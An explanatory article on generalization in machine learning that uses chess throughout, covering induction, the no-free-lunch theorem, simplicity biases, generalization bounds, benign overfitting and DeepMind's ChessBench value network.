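# Generalization in machine learning and agents: acting well in unseen situations from limited experience

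## What generalization means and why an agent needs it

Generalization is the ability to use what one learned in past situations to perform well in new ones. It is a central topic in the psychology of learning and in machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds systems that learn from examples. Suppose, for instance, that a club chess player considers moving her queen to a certain square and sees at once that an enemy pawn would capture it there. She drops the idea because the queen is the strongest piece, usually valued at about nine pawns. She recognises the blunder even though, twenty-five moves into an ordinary game, the exact arrangement of pieces has almost certainly never occurred before, in her own games or in anyone else's.

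This case meets the definition's three conditions. The player's experience is limited to perhaps a few thousand games, some books and a teacher. The situation is new to her. She also judges it correctly because of what that experience taught her, so a player who reached the same verdict by tossing a coin would not be generalizing.

### The basic vocabulary

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes a machine learning system as learning a rule, usually called a model, that assigns an action to every situation. A chess model, for example, might take a position and estimate White's chance of winning. The system learns from examples called the training data, and researchers check the result on further examples they hold back, called the test set. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), for instance, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took their training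 positions from games people played on the website Lichess in February 2023, and their test positions from games played the following month. The loss measures how wrong the model is in a single case. If a strong chess program gives White a 70% chance and the model answers 40%, the loss could be the 30-point difference.

A distribution is the source of the positions, described by how likely each one is to occur. Amateur games online are one distribution, grandmaster games another. Write D for the distribution, f for the model and L(f, s) for its loss on position s. What one would like to know is the average loss over everything that D might produce, which the field calls the risk:

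R(f) = average of L(f, s) over positions s from D

Nobody can compute this directly, because nobody has all the positions. What one can compute is the average over the n training examples:

R̂(f) = [L(f, s₁) + … + L(f, sₙ)] / n

The difference R(f) − R̂(f) is the generalization gap. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a paper in the philosophy of machine learning, describes it as the gap between what you see and what you get. A model whose average error is 2 points on its training positions and 5 points on new ones has a gap of 3 points. The model's average error on a test set estimates R(f) if the test positions come from the same source and the model never learned from them.

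An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment to bring about outcomes. In chess, it moves pieces to win. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. A value function estimates how well things will turn out from a given position, or after a given move in it. A model that only estimates winning chances does not yet play chess, but an agent can easily turn those estimates into a policy by comparing the value after each legal move and playing the best one.

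Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to higher reward become more likely. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess this way by playing against itself. Developers usually pre-train a language model on a very large, general body of text, then fine-tune it on something smaller and more specific, such as a collection of annotated chess games.

### Why a record of past positions is not enough

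An agent needs to generalize when it can neither calculate the right move exactly nor look it up. Shannon (1950) argued in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that both methods are impractical for chess. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 10^3 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120. A machine that checked one of these lines every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. A "dictionary" with the correct move for each position would need about 10^43 entries by his estimate.

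That count was rough. Tromp's *John's Chess Playground* now puts the number of legal positions at approximately 4.8 × 10^44. Since nobody can list them all, Tromp worked from random samples, with help from the chess programmer Peter Österlund. *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* explains that, for each candidate position, they looked for either a game that leads to it or a proof that no game can. In a sample of one million, 56,011 were legal, from which Tromp estimated a total of (4.79 ± 0.04) × 10^44 at 95% confidence, as he reported in the forum thread *On the number of chess positions*.

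By comparison, the 530 million positions that Ruoss and colleagues collected to train a chess-playing network cover about one legal position in 10^36. A collection a billion times larger would still cover only one in 10^27. A lookup table built from such a collection would therefore fail on almost all legal positions.

The count of legal positions exaggerates the difficulty, because most of them are absurd and no sensible game would reach them. The difficulty depends on the distribution of positions an agent actually meets. In the same study, 14.7% of the test positions also appeared in the training data, mostly from the early moves, where many players follow the same popular openings. A table built from ten million games would therefore have an answer for about one position in seven, and for few positions after the opening. Situations repeat even less in everyday life, where, as the cognitive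 scientists Thalmann and Schulz (2025) point out, people never observe the same object in the same circumstances again.

### Cases that test the definition

A lookup table with correct entries plays perfectly in the situations it has recorded, and its loss on the training data is zero. It has no entries for other situations, so it does not generalize. The page *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* on the website If Anyone Builds It gives an everyday example. Alice, new in town, memorizes the route to each shop she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her own routes, but she will struggle when she has to drive somewhere new.

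A complete table, with all 4.8 × 10^44 entries correct, would never make a mistake, but it would not generalize, because no position would be new to it. Somebody watching its games could not tell it from an extremely good learner. We therefore need to know what a player had already seen, as well as how it plays, to judge whether it generalizes.

Memory is still useful. Shannon proposed storing a few hundred standard openings in his machine and remarked that chess masters also play the opening from memory. A table can even generalize if it answers an unrecorded position with the move stored for the most similar recorded one. In machine learning, this is called a nearest-neighbour method. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) note in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that such methods depend on a suitable representation, which here means a good way to judge which positions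 are similar. That is difficult because two positions can differ by a single pawn, with the queen safe in only one of them.

A hand-written engine is harder to classify. Shannon's proposed chess program looks a few moves ahead, assumes that the opponent will make the best reply, and scores the resulting positions with a formula. A queen counts 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The formula subtracts half a point for each weak pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and then subtracts the opponent's total, calculated the same way. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces this combination of search and evaluation from the earliest days of computer chess to Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

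Such an engine would detect the club player's blunder immediately, and Shannon expected it to sacrifice its own queen whenever the gain lay within its range of calculation. It can do this in positions that neither it nor its author has ever seen. But by the definition it does not generalize, because it has learned nothing. Shannon named as its chief weakness that it "will not learn by mistakes". The principles in its formula are, he wrote, "only generalizations from empirical evidence of numerous games", and chess players made those generalizations. The rest of its strength comes from calculating with the rules of chess, which its programmer supplied.

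For someone who only wants to win at chess, an engine that plays well in new positions generalizes enough, whether the engine or its designers did the learning. Who did the learning matters once the task changes. Deep Blue could not even play checkers, as *If Anyone Builds It* observes, and someone would have had to write the missing parts. This is why the AI researcher François Chollet defines levels of generalization by what the designer had foreseen as well as what the system had encountered.

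A lucky guess can be right in a new situation without any learning. A player who picks at random among 30 legal moves will find the single best one about once in thirty tries, and someone who saw only that position couldn't distinguish the guess from insight. The difference becomes clear over a whole game. Shannon played a few games against random moves and generally gave checkmate within four or five moves. He put the chance of random play beating Mikhail Botvinnik, then the world champion, at around 10^-75. Risk is defined as an average because one success is hardly any evidence of learning. A small generalization gap doesn't prove generalization either. Random play has a gap of zero because it is just as bad in old positions as in new ones.

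A learner can also form a rule that is too broad. A chess beginner who has lost her queen a dozen times concludes that she must never let anyone capture it. The rule serves her well in most new positions, but when she reaches one where giving up the queen forces checkmate, she doesn't even consider the move. This is over-generalization, applying something learned to a new situation where it fails. Ilievski and colleagues describe it in machines as confident false prediction that ignores a critical difference, and their examples include the invented facts that language models produce. People over-generalize when they stereotype. The opposite fault, under-generalization, occurs when a change that should not matter makes the answer wrong, as when a slight disturbance of the camera makes a vision system misjudge an object.

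The beginner's mistake comes from how she learned. Her dozen lost games fit both "never lose the queen" and "never lose the queen for nothing", and she adopted the first, broader rule. How much this harms her depends on the distribution of games she plays. If her opponents rarely allow a queen sacrifice, the rule may not hurt her for years.

### How psychologists use the word

Psychologists often define generalization without requiring success. Thalmann and Schulz, for example, define it broadly as using previously acquired knowledge to respond to previously unobserved objects. By this definition, the beginner generalizes even though her answer is wrong.

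Much of the evidence on how people generalize comes from two kinds of experiment. In category learning, participants learn to sort items into groups, such as faces into families by nose size and hair colour, and then sort items they have not seen. In function learning, they learn how one quantity depends on another, such as how the severity of symptoms depends on the dose of a poison, and then predict the outcome for new doses. People are highly accurate for values between those they have seen, and well above chance for values outside that range.

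They appear to do this either by applying a simple rule, such as "small nose, so family A", or by comparing the new face with all the faces they remember and judging by overall similarity. According to the studies that Thalmann and Schulz review, people tend to start with a rule and shift slowly towards similarity as the same examples are repeated.

The preference for rules can make people generalize worse. Vermaercke and colleagues (2014) trained humans and rats on two sets of categories. A single feature was enough to sort the first set, while the second required weighing two features together. Both species learned both sets equally well. On new items, the rats did about as well with either set, but the humans' performance dropped substantially on the second, which no simple rule could capture. Similarly, people learning a quadratic function often approximate it with a straight line. Thalmann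 and Schulz conclude that people rely too heavily on rules.

Some of the confusion between disciplines comes from using "generalization" to mean several things. Ilievski and colleagues distinguish the process of forming something general from examples, the product of that process, such as a concept or rule, and the use of that product on new data. For the club player, the process was years of games, the product is her sense of where a queen is unsafe, and the use is applying that sense at the board. Cognitive scientists usually call the process abstraction, while machine learning researchers mostly measure the use. Ilievski and colleagues argue that humans and machines learn through different processes, and that humans end up with concepts and rules while machines end up with statistical patterns, so the two generalize differently. If they are right, equal scores on one test are weak evidence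 that a human and a machine will score equally on another.

Both disciplines also have trouble making sure that a test is new to whoever takes it. Psychologists often invent artificial objects for their experiments because adult participants have a lifetime of unrecorded experience. People who test AI systems now face much the same problem because the training data have grown so large. Thalmann and Schulz recommend measuring an ability with tasks from several domains, all unfamiliar to the test taker, so that a good score cannot come from memory alone.

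## Why examples can tell a learner about cases it has not seen

A learner that passes a test of entirely new cases must have drawn conclusions about them from old ones. Philosophers call this induction. People rely on it every day, but it is hard to explain why it should work.

### The problem of induction

The philosopher David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that logic alone cannot show that the future will resemble the past. The sun has risen every day so far, but supposing that it will not rise tomorrow involves no contradiction. Induction's good record does not justify it either, because relying on that record assumes that what worked in the past will work in the future, which is what needs justifying.

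In the twentieth century, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman added a second difficulty. Even if the future resembles the past, it could do so in many ways. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If all emeralds are green, the ones miners first dig up in 2031 will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, those will be blue.

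The club player has the same problem. Her games fit the rule "a queen that a pawn can capture is in danger", but they fit the rule "a queen that a pawn can capture is in danger until 2030 and safe afterwards" just as well. She would never consider the second rule, but her reason for ignoring it can't come from the games, since they support both rules equally.

### Eight rules that fit five examples

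Suppose a learner has to sort chess moves into blunders and acceptable moves using three yes-or-no facts: whether an enemy pawn attacks the square where the piece lands, whether the piece is worth more than a pawn, and whether the move gives check. These facts can combine in eight ways. A rule labels each combination as a blunder or acceptable, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules.

A teacher now gives the right labels for five of the eight combinations. This eliminates most of the rules and leaves 2^3 = 8, one for each way of labelling the three combinations the learner has not seen. Suppose the learner guesses that the first two are blunders and the third is acceptable. Its score depends on which of the eight rules is the true one:

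| First unseen case | Second unseen case | Third unseen case | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| blunder | blunder | blunder | 2 |
| blunder | blunder | acceptable | 3 |
| blunder | acceptable | blunder | 1 |
| blunder | acceptable | acceptable | 2 |
| acceptable | blunder | blunder | 1 |
| acceptable | blunder | acceptable | 2 |
| acceptable | acceptable | blunder | 0 |
| acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | 1 |

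The scores add up to 12, an average of 1.5 out of 3, or 50%. Any other guess has the same average, because for each unseen combination four of the rules classify it as a blunder and four do not. More examples would not help, because even after seven labels two rules remain, and they give different labels to the eighth combination.

If there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, then k^(n−m) rules fit m examples, and for any unseen input, each label is given by exactly k^(n−m−1) of those rules (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, 2026). The best-known result of this kind is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Averaged over all possible problems with two labels, every learning method labels 50% of unseen cases correctly (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*,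 2023). A method that does better than chance on some problems must therefore do worse than chance on others.

Ebtekar and colleagues test the idea that some rules are obviously more sensible than others. They use the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round after 18, like a clock with 19 hours. A learner sees that an unknown rule turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that the rule leaves every number unchanged, including 0. But the formula x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fits the three examples just as well, and it turns 0 into 9. About 288 quintillion rules fit the examples, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible answers for 0.

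Ebtekar and colleagues show that a learner who tries to infer from earlier problems that plain formulas tend to work faces the same difficulty one level up. The same counting applies to the series of problems, because every possible rule for the next problem is consistent with whatever rules were behind the first hundred.

Evolution has the same limitation. Suppose every possible rule is wired into the same number of creatures, and each day only those that answer one question correctly survive. After three days, all the survivors give the right answers for 4, 8 and 11. If the fourth day brings a new number, only one in 19 of them survives, the same fraction as if there had been no earlier selection.

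A learner that does better than chance must therefore have an inductive bias, something that makes it prefer one rule to another when both fit the data equally well. The bias must also suit the problems the learner meets. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* distinguishes two kinds of bias, following a 1997 textbook by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. A restriction bias excludes some rules from the start, as when a learner considers only straight lines. A preference bias keeps every rule available but favours some of them. The beginner who concluded that she must never lose her queen had a preference bias for the rule with fewer conditions.

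### Whether real problems are mostly simple

The 50% average gives every rule equal weight, and nearly all of those rules have no pattern. Goldblum and colleagues argue that the theorem therefore matters little in practice, because almost all real problems come from the few rules that do have one.

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data, makes this precise. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than itself. At most about one string in 500,000 has a program that is 20 or more bits shorter than the string. So if the labels in real datasets were typical of all possible labels, nobody could compress them.

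The labels in many datasets compress well. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on a range of datasets and used each network to compress the labels, storing the network and the corrections needed to recover the labels exactly. For most datasets, this took far less space than the labels alone.

They also tested image networks on tables of data about subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, turning each row into a small picture with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures have no particular connection, so the assumptions about photographs built into the networks were of no use. The networks still performed well on new rows.

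The same study found a bias towards simplicity in language models. The researchers generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured the probability that GPT-3, a 2020 model, assigned to each. The probability fell exponentially as the formula got longer, and larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly. Even untrained copies of the older GPT-2, with random parameters, produced repetitive sequences far more often than chance would, so part of the bias must come from the network's design.

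This is good evidence that networks and published datasets share a bias toward simplicity. It is weaker evidence about the world, because people tend to collect and publish data in which they expect to find something. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* similarly suggests that some of the simplicity comes from how scientists classify things and assemble datasets. The evidence also doesn't resolve Hume's problem of induction because, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, arguing from the past success of simple rules relies on induction again.

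The most ambitious version of the preference for simplicity is Solomonoff induction, which the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program has a weight of about 1/1,000 and a 20-bit program about 1/1,000,000. Programs that predict the observations badly lose weight, and the method predicts what comes next by combining the programs' predictions according to their remaining weights.

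Solomonoff induction has a strong guarantee about its total loss, measured in bits. A predictor loses one bit when it gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, and two bits when it gave it 1/4. Over the whole sequence, the loss of Solomonoff induction exceeds that of any given program by at most about the program's length in bits. If some 1,000-bit program predicts the data perfectly, the total loss is at most about 1,000 bits, even after billions of observations. However, no computer can carry out the method, because there is no general way to find out which programs will ever produce an output.

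Another objection, this one of principle, is that simplicity depends on the language of description. In English, "green" is simpler than "grue", whose definition needs a date. But another language could have "grue" and "bleen" as its basic words, where a thing is bleen if someone examines it before 2030 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. In that language "green" needs a date, because it means grue for things examined before 2030 and bleen for the rest. One can describe any preference as a preference for simplicity by choosing a language with short names for whatever one prefers.

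The choice of description language can affect what a learner infers, because learners never have unlimited data. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that, for sequences up to any fixed length, a sufficiently contrived language can make Solomonoff's method favor anything. The usual answer to this concern is that the choice stops mattering with enough data, since a fixed-length program can translate one language into another, and so switching languages changes every description length by at most a constant.

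They propose replacing simplicity with accessibility. A piece of information is accessible if a short instruction is enough to retrieve it, given what one already has. Someone without a copy of *Hamlet* may have to write out most of the text to specify it, while someone with an internet connection can retrieve it with a one-line command. The club player already has a language, the rules of chess and her teacher's advice, and from that starting point the 2030 rule takes a longer instruction to specify than the ordinary one.

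Ebtekar and colleagues prove that if Solomonoff induction can consult all of this background, a rival can beat it substantially only by containing extra information about the data it has to predict. This removes much of the arbitrariness, because the background includes every language the learner can use. But they acknowledge that nobody can be sure the method will predict well, only that no realistic alternative would do much better.

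### How many examples a limited set of rules needs

If a learner chooses from a limited set of rules, we can use statistics to estimate how far a rule's performance on the training data might differ from its performance on new cases.

Take a single rule, chosen before anyone looks at the data, and count 1 for each mistake and 0 otherwise. The training error over n independent examples behaves like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The probability that it differs from the true risk by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). But a learner chooses its rule after looking at the data, and if it has many to choose from, some of them will look good by luck. For a set H containing |H| rules, the probability that any of them is off by more than ε is at most |H| times as large. Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the bound for a finite class of rules. With probability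 at least 1 − δ,

generalization gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

Suppose H contains every rule that can be written in 20 bits, which is 2^20, or about a million rules. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the bound with 100 examples is 0.296, so a rule that makes no mistakes in training could still be wrong about 30% of the time on new cases. With 10,000 examples, the bound falls to 0.030, or 3 percentage points.

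The bound depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm, so a learner can choose from a very large set. Goldblum and colleagues consider trying 100 million different models on 20,000 held-back examples and keeping the best. They state that, with 99% probability, luck inflates the winner's score by less than 3.4 percentage points over its accuracy on new examples. Their own formula gives an even smaller figure, about 2.4.

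The bound requires old and new cases to come independently from the same distribution, and it limits only the average error. A rule that misjudges 1% of positions might get every position of some rare type wrong, such as those where a pawn should become a knight rather than a queen. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes statistical guarantees the wrong standard for tasks such as arithmetic and logical deduction, where every well-formed question has a correct answer. They want researchers to aim instead for exact learning, which minimizes the error on the worst possible input. A learner with a low average error may have picked up a shortcut that works on nearly all the usual cases but fails on others.

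The gap between training error and later error can be small even when both errors are large, as with random play. In the example with 19 numbers, there are 361 straight-line formulas and 361 formulas that begin with x³ − 4x², so the same bound applies to both sets. If the true rule is a straight line, a learner restricted to the second set will usually do badly in training and about equally badly afterwards. The theory gives a reason to use a small set of rules, but it doesn't show which small set to use.

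Many sets of rules are infinite, so theorists measure their flexibility instead of counting their rules. One such measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that a set of rules can label in every possible way. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* gives the central theorem that training error is a reliable guide to error on new examples for every rule in a set, whatever the distribution, if and only if the set's VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension need not match the number of adjustable parameters. The curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, but their VC dimension is infinite because a curve that oscillates fast enough can fit almost anything.

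### Why large networks are a puzzle

The bound for finite classes is useless for a modern neural network. The largest chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained has 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits per parameter, the class contains 2^(4.32 billion) possible rules. With 530 million examples, the bound on the gap is about 1.7. Because the error always lies between 0 and 1, the gap can never exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out. Even 1.7 is optimistic, because the bound assumes independent examples and positions from the same game are not independent.

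*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* recounts a 2017 experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, which suggests that training can reach more than a small part of this enormous class. They took a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories and replaced the training labels with random ones, so a picture of a frog might be labelled as a truck. The networks fitted these labels almost perfectly, although there was no pattern to learn. On new pictures with random labels, nobody can expect to be right more than one time in ten. When trained on the true labels, the same networks classified new pictures well.

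Any guarantee that depends only on which rules the network can learn must hold for both the real and the random labels. It must therefore allow for the gap of about 90 points that the random labels produce, so it cannot explain the small gap on the real ones. The researchers also switched off the usual methods for discouraging complicated solutions, such as a penalty on large parameters. The networks did slightly worse but still generalized, so these methods were not the main reason for the small gap either.

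Networks that fit noisy data exactly often predict nearly as well as possible, even though one would expect fitting the noise to hurt them. This is called benign interpolation, or benign overfitting. Suppose that one label in ten in a chess database is wrong at random. A network that reproduces every label has zero training error, but even the best possible rule is wrong 10% of the time on new data with the same noise. The gap between the network's training error and its error on new data is therefore at least 10 points, no matter how much data there is, so a bound on this gap that shrinks to zero as the data grow cannot apply to such a network.

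In 2019, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues drew attention to a related effect called double descent. In several kinds of model, they found that test error first followed the traditional view: it fell as the model got larger and could capture more of the real pattern, then rose as the model began to fit the noise. Once the model was large enough to just fit all the training data, making it larger still reduced the test error again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces the effect back at least to work from 1989.

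### Competing explanations

Most explanations start from the fact that a large model can fit the same data in many ways. Something must determine which solution training finds, and it may favour simple ones. Linear models show how such a preference can arise without anyone planning it. Suppose a model has two parameters, and fitting the data requires only that w₁ + w₂ = 2. Then (5, −3), (2, 0) and (1, 1) all fit perfectly. The standard training method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If it starts from zero, it arrives at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of squares.

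This also explains double descent in linear models. When a model has as many parameters as examples, usually only one solution fits, and it may need huge positive and negative values to fit the noise. Adding parameters creates more solutions, and the smallest of them often has much less extreme values.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* summarizes a 2021 analysis by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, who describe how the fitted function can be the sum of a smooth part, which makes the predictions, and narrow spikes, which fit the noisy labels. Each spike affects so little of the space around it that it rarely spoils a prediction. Researchers have worked this out in detail for linear models and some simplified networks. It remains a conjecture that deep networks, which are not linear, choose in a similar way among functions that fit the training data equally well.

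It is also unclear where the preference comes from. If it came from the training method, networks fitted in other ways should generalize much worse. Wilson cites an experiment in which Chiang and colleagues drew parameters at random until a setting fitted the data. The resulting networks generalized about as well as normally trained ones. This suggests that solutions that generalize take up far more of the space of possible settings than solutions that do not, so almost any search will find them. Ebtekar and colleagues report a related result, in which Buzaglo and colleagues proved that a disproportionate share of the possible settings of a wide network compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute.

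A second group of explanations repairs the bound itself. Instead of treating all rules alike, the analyst gives each rule h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The term ln|H| then becomes ln(1/P(h)), where h is the rule that the learner actually chose. In the version that Wilson uses,

risk ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

If the weight P(h) halves with every bit of a rule's description, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.69 times the size in bits of the compressed network. The bound then depends on the size of the compressed file rather than the number of possible rules. To bring the chess network's bound down to 10 points, someone would have to compress its 540 megabytes to about 2 megabytes without harming its play. PAC-Bayes bounds save further bits by covering a range of similar networks at once, because if many neighbouring settings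 work equally well, the description doesn't have to specify the exact one.

These bounds can be informative. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues guaranteed, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters would misclassify at most 16.6% of new pictures when sorting them into ten categories. The bounds also distinguish real labels from random ones, which the older theory could not do. A network that has fitted random labels has in effect stored them, so it does not compress. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy found that their bound for images of handwritten digits limited the error when the labels were real but guaranteed nothing when they were random.

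Wilson argues from such results that deep learning is not exceptional and that understanding it doesn't require rethinking generalization. He reproduces its supposed mysteries in much simpler models. One is a polynomial with terms up to x^150 and a penalty on each term that grows with the power of x. The model can use all its terms, but it uses the high ones only when the low ones don't fit. It finds a reasonable curve when the data has a simple pattern, and it can also fit pure noise perfectly. A similar polynomial with terms up to x^15 matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalized version of itself, on small and large datasets.

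He argues convincingly that these effects are not unique to neural networks. He calls it an open question why larger networks end up with more compressible solutions than smaller ones. He also accepts that deep networks are unusual in other ways, above all in learning for themselves which features of the data matter.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* argues that none of this is a full explanation. In the classical theory, simplicity is a property of a set of rules, and a theorem links it to a small gap between training and test error regardless of how the data are distributed. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of a single rule, for which the paper finds no comparable theorem. It suggests that the word "simplicity" may make a substantial assumption about the data look like a principle of method.

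Wilson's bound applies to single rules, but it is not the missing theorem, because it holds for any weights fixed in advance. Someone who describes rules in the language of grue could give the largest weights to rules that change in 2030, and the bound would still be valid, though much looser, because the rules that fit real data have long descriptions in that language. The bound thus explains why a network that fits its data and also compresses well will do well on new cases from the same source, but not why such networks exist for data like photographs and chess positions.

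There are several ways to fill the gap, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* is cautious about all of them. Saying that the world is simple doesn't help much when the main evidence for it is the success we are trying to explain. A more modest approach is to look for structure in one domain at a time. Teney and colleagues, for instance, argued in 2025 that the simplicity bias of a common type of network is close to ideal for images but unsuitable for some other tasks, including learning from tables. This is compatible with what Goldblum and colleagues found when they turned tables into pictures, because a bias can be good enough for learning a task without being the best one for it.

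Ebtekar and colleagues instead look for a general answer, and suggest that large networks roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, with everything the network has already learned as its background. Besides the results on wide networks, they cite language models that pick up a new pattern from a few examples in their input, and a network that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on the output of random programs. That network learned to predict sequences in a way that resembles Solomonoff's method. The no-free-lunch argument applies to its training data too, so the data alone cannot explain its success on new sequences. The network must also have had a suitable bias before training.

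The authors call their evidence preliminary. Their optimum also assumes unlimited computing time, but a real network does a limited amount of computation for each answer. The theory therefore describes what an ideal learner would do with its information and does not yet predict how well a particular network will generalize.

All the bounds so far assume that old and new cases come from one distribution. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, object that nobody could verify this assumption, even in principle, and they show how much one can prove without it. Their bounds have the form

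error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + dissimilarity between the two

The bound is especially clear for a method that fits its data exactly with the smallest possible solution, as in the example with w₁ and w₂. Suppose the method fits the old cases alone, then fits the old and new cases together. The average squared error of the first solution on the new cases is at most the increase in squared size from the first solution to the second, multiplied by a factor. This factor measures how much a function can still vary on the new cases when it is zero on all the old ones. If the new cases require little increase in size and lie close to the old ones, the error must be small, whatever process produced the new cases.

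This explains, without appealing to chance, how fitting the data exactly can be harmless. It covers fewer methods than the probabilistic theory, and Raginsky and Recht note that PAC-Bayes bounds do not carry over straightforwardly. It also depends on how one measures the size of a solution, and that choice is again an inductive bias. Nobody can calculate the bound until the new cases have arrived with their correct answers. Until then, a learner can only assume that new cases will resemble the old ones closely enough, which is the assumption Hume could not justify.

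## Recognising a bad chess move in a position never seen before

A club player who puts her queen where a pawn can take it will probably lose, but the game may last another thirty moves. Individual chess moves aren't scored, and the only result is a win, a draw or a loss at the end. To reject the move at once, a learner must have learned to connect it with a result that comes much later, even in a position whose result it has never observed.

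### From the result of a game to the value of a move

Suppose a program plays 40 moves, one of them a blunder, and loses. If the result is its only feedback, the simplest kind of reinforcement learning makes all 40 moves less likely, including the 39 good ones. This works in the long run because good moves appear in wins more often than blunders do, but the program needs many games to tell them apart.

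A value function gives a learner feedback before the final outcome. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever gave Patel the example of a chess player who loses a piece and knows straight away that something went wrong, without playing on to the end. He added that training also works without value functions, but more slowly.

AlphaZero learns to value positions from games against itself. Its network estimates the result from each position on a scale from −1 to 1 (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021). The program stores positions from these games with the final results, and adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to those results. Suppose that in 1,000 stored positions one side is a queen down without compensation, and that this side loses 950 of the games. The positions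 all differ, so the program can't average many results for any one of them. But the same parameters produce every estimate, and giving that side a low estimate in all positions of this kind reduces the total error. The network then also gives a low estimate to a new position of this kind the first time it arises.

Judging a move is now a matter of comparison. Write Q(s, a) for the estimated value of playing move a in position s. The cost of the move is how far it falls short of the best one:

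cost(a) = highest Q(s, b) over all legal moves b − Q(s, a)

Engines usually score positions in pawns. Ruoss and colleagues convert these scores into a percentage chance of winning with a formula from Lichess, 100 / (1 + e^(−0.368 × score)). An equal position comes out at 50%, a position one pawn down at 41%, and a position nine pawns down at 3.5%. From an equal position, losing a pawn lowers the chance of winning by about 9 percentage points, and losing the queen for nothing lowers it by about 46. If giving up the queen forces checkmate, the move has a value of 100% and doesn't lower the chance of winning at all. An accurate value function therefore avoids the beginner's mistake of never giving up the queen.

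### The ChessBench experiment

Strong chess programs still combine evaluation with search, as Shannon proposed. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how well a network could play using only its value estimates. They built a dataset called ChessBench from 530 million positions in 10 million Lichess games. Stockfish 16, the strongest engine of the time, spent 0.05 seconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion move values and would have taken a single processor 24 years.

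They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters, the type of network behind today's language models, on these values. It receives a position, written as 77 characters of text, and one legal move. It returns a probability for each of 128 equal intervals between a 0% and a 100% chance of winning, and training shifts probability towards the interval that contains Stockfish's estimate. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest average chance of winning. It never examines the opponent's replies, but *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) classes this kind of player as a search one move deep because it considers every legal move before choosing.

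The researchers tested the network on 10,000 puzzles, in which a player must find a whole sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the starting positions were in the training data, against 14.7% for the ordinary test set. The network solved 95.4% of the puzzles. It also played a tournament against other programs:

| Player | Searches ahead | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench network | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
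| AlphaZero, value estimates only | no | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value estimates only | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero with search | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's principles. Ruoss and colleagues caution that the programs differ in their training and in what they know about the earlier moves of a game, so small differences in the table mean little. But Stockfish leads the network by 412 points, a gap at which the stronger player is expected to score about 91%, counting draws as half. The network failed 4.6% of the puzzles, and Stockfish 0.2%. Search added a similar number of points, more than 400, to each of the two programs that appear both with and without it.

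Learned evaluation has improved since then. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a newer network for Leela, with 191 million parameters. Versions of Leela that combined this kind of network with search won several elite computer tournaments in which Stockfish also played.

### Why it did better against people than against programs

The ChessBench network played blitz, a fast form of chess, on Lichess. It reached a rating of 2895 over 174 games against people, which is grandmaster level on that site, but only 2299 over 228 games against bots. If both ratings were on the same scale, a player rated 2895 would score about 97% against one rated 2299.

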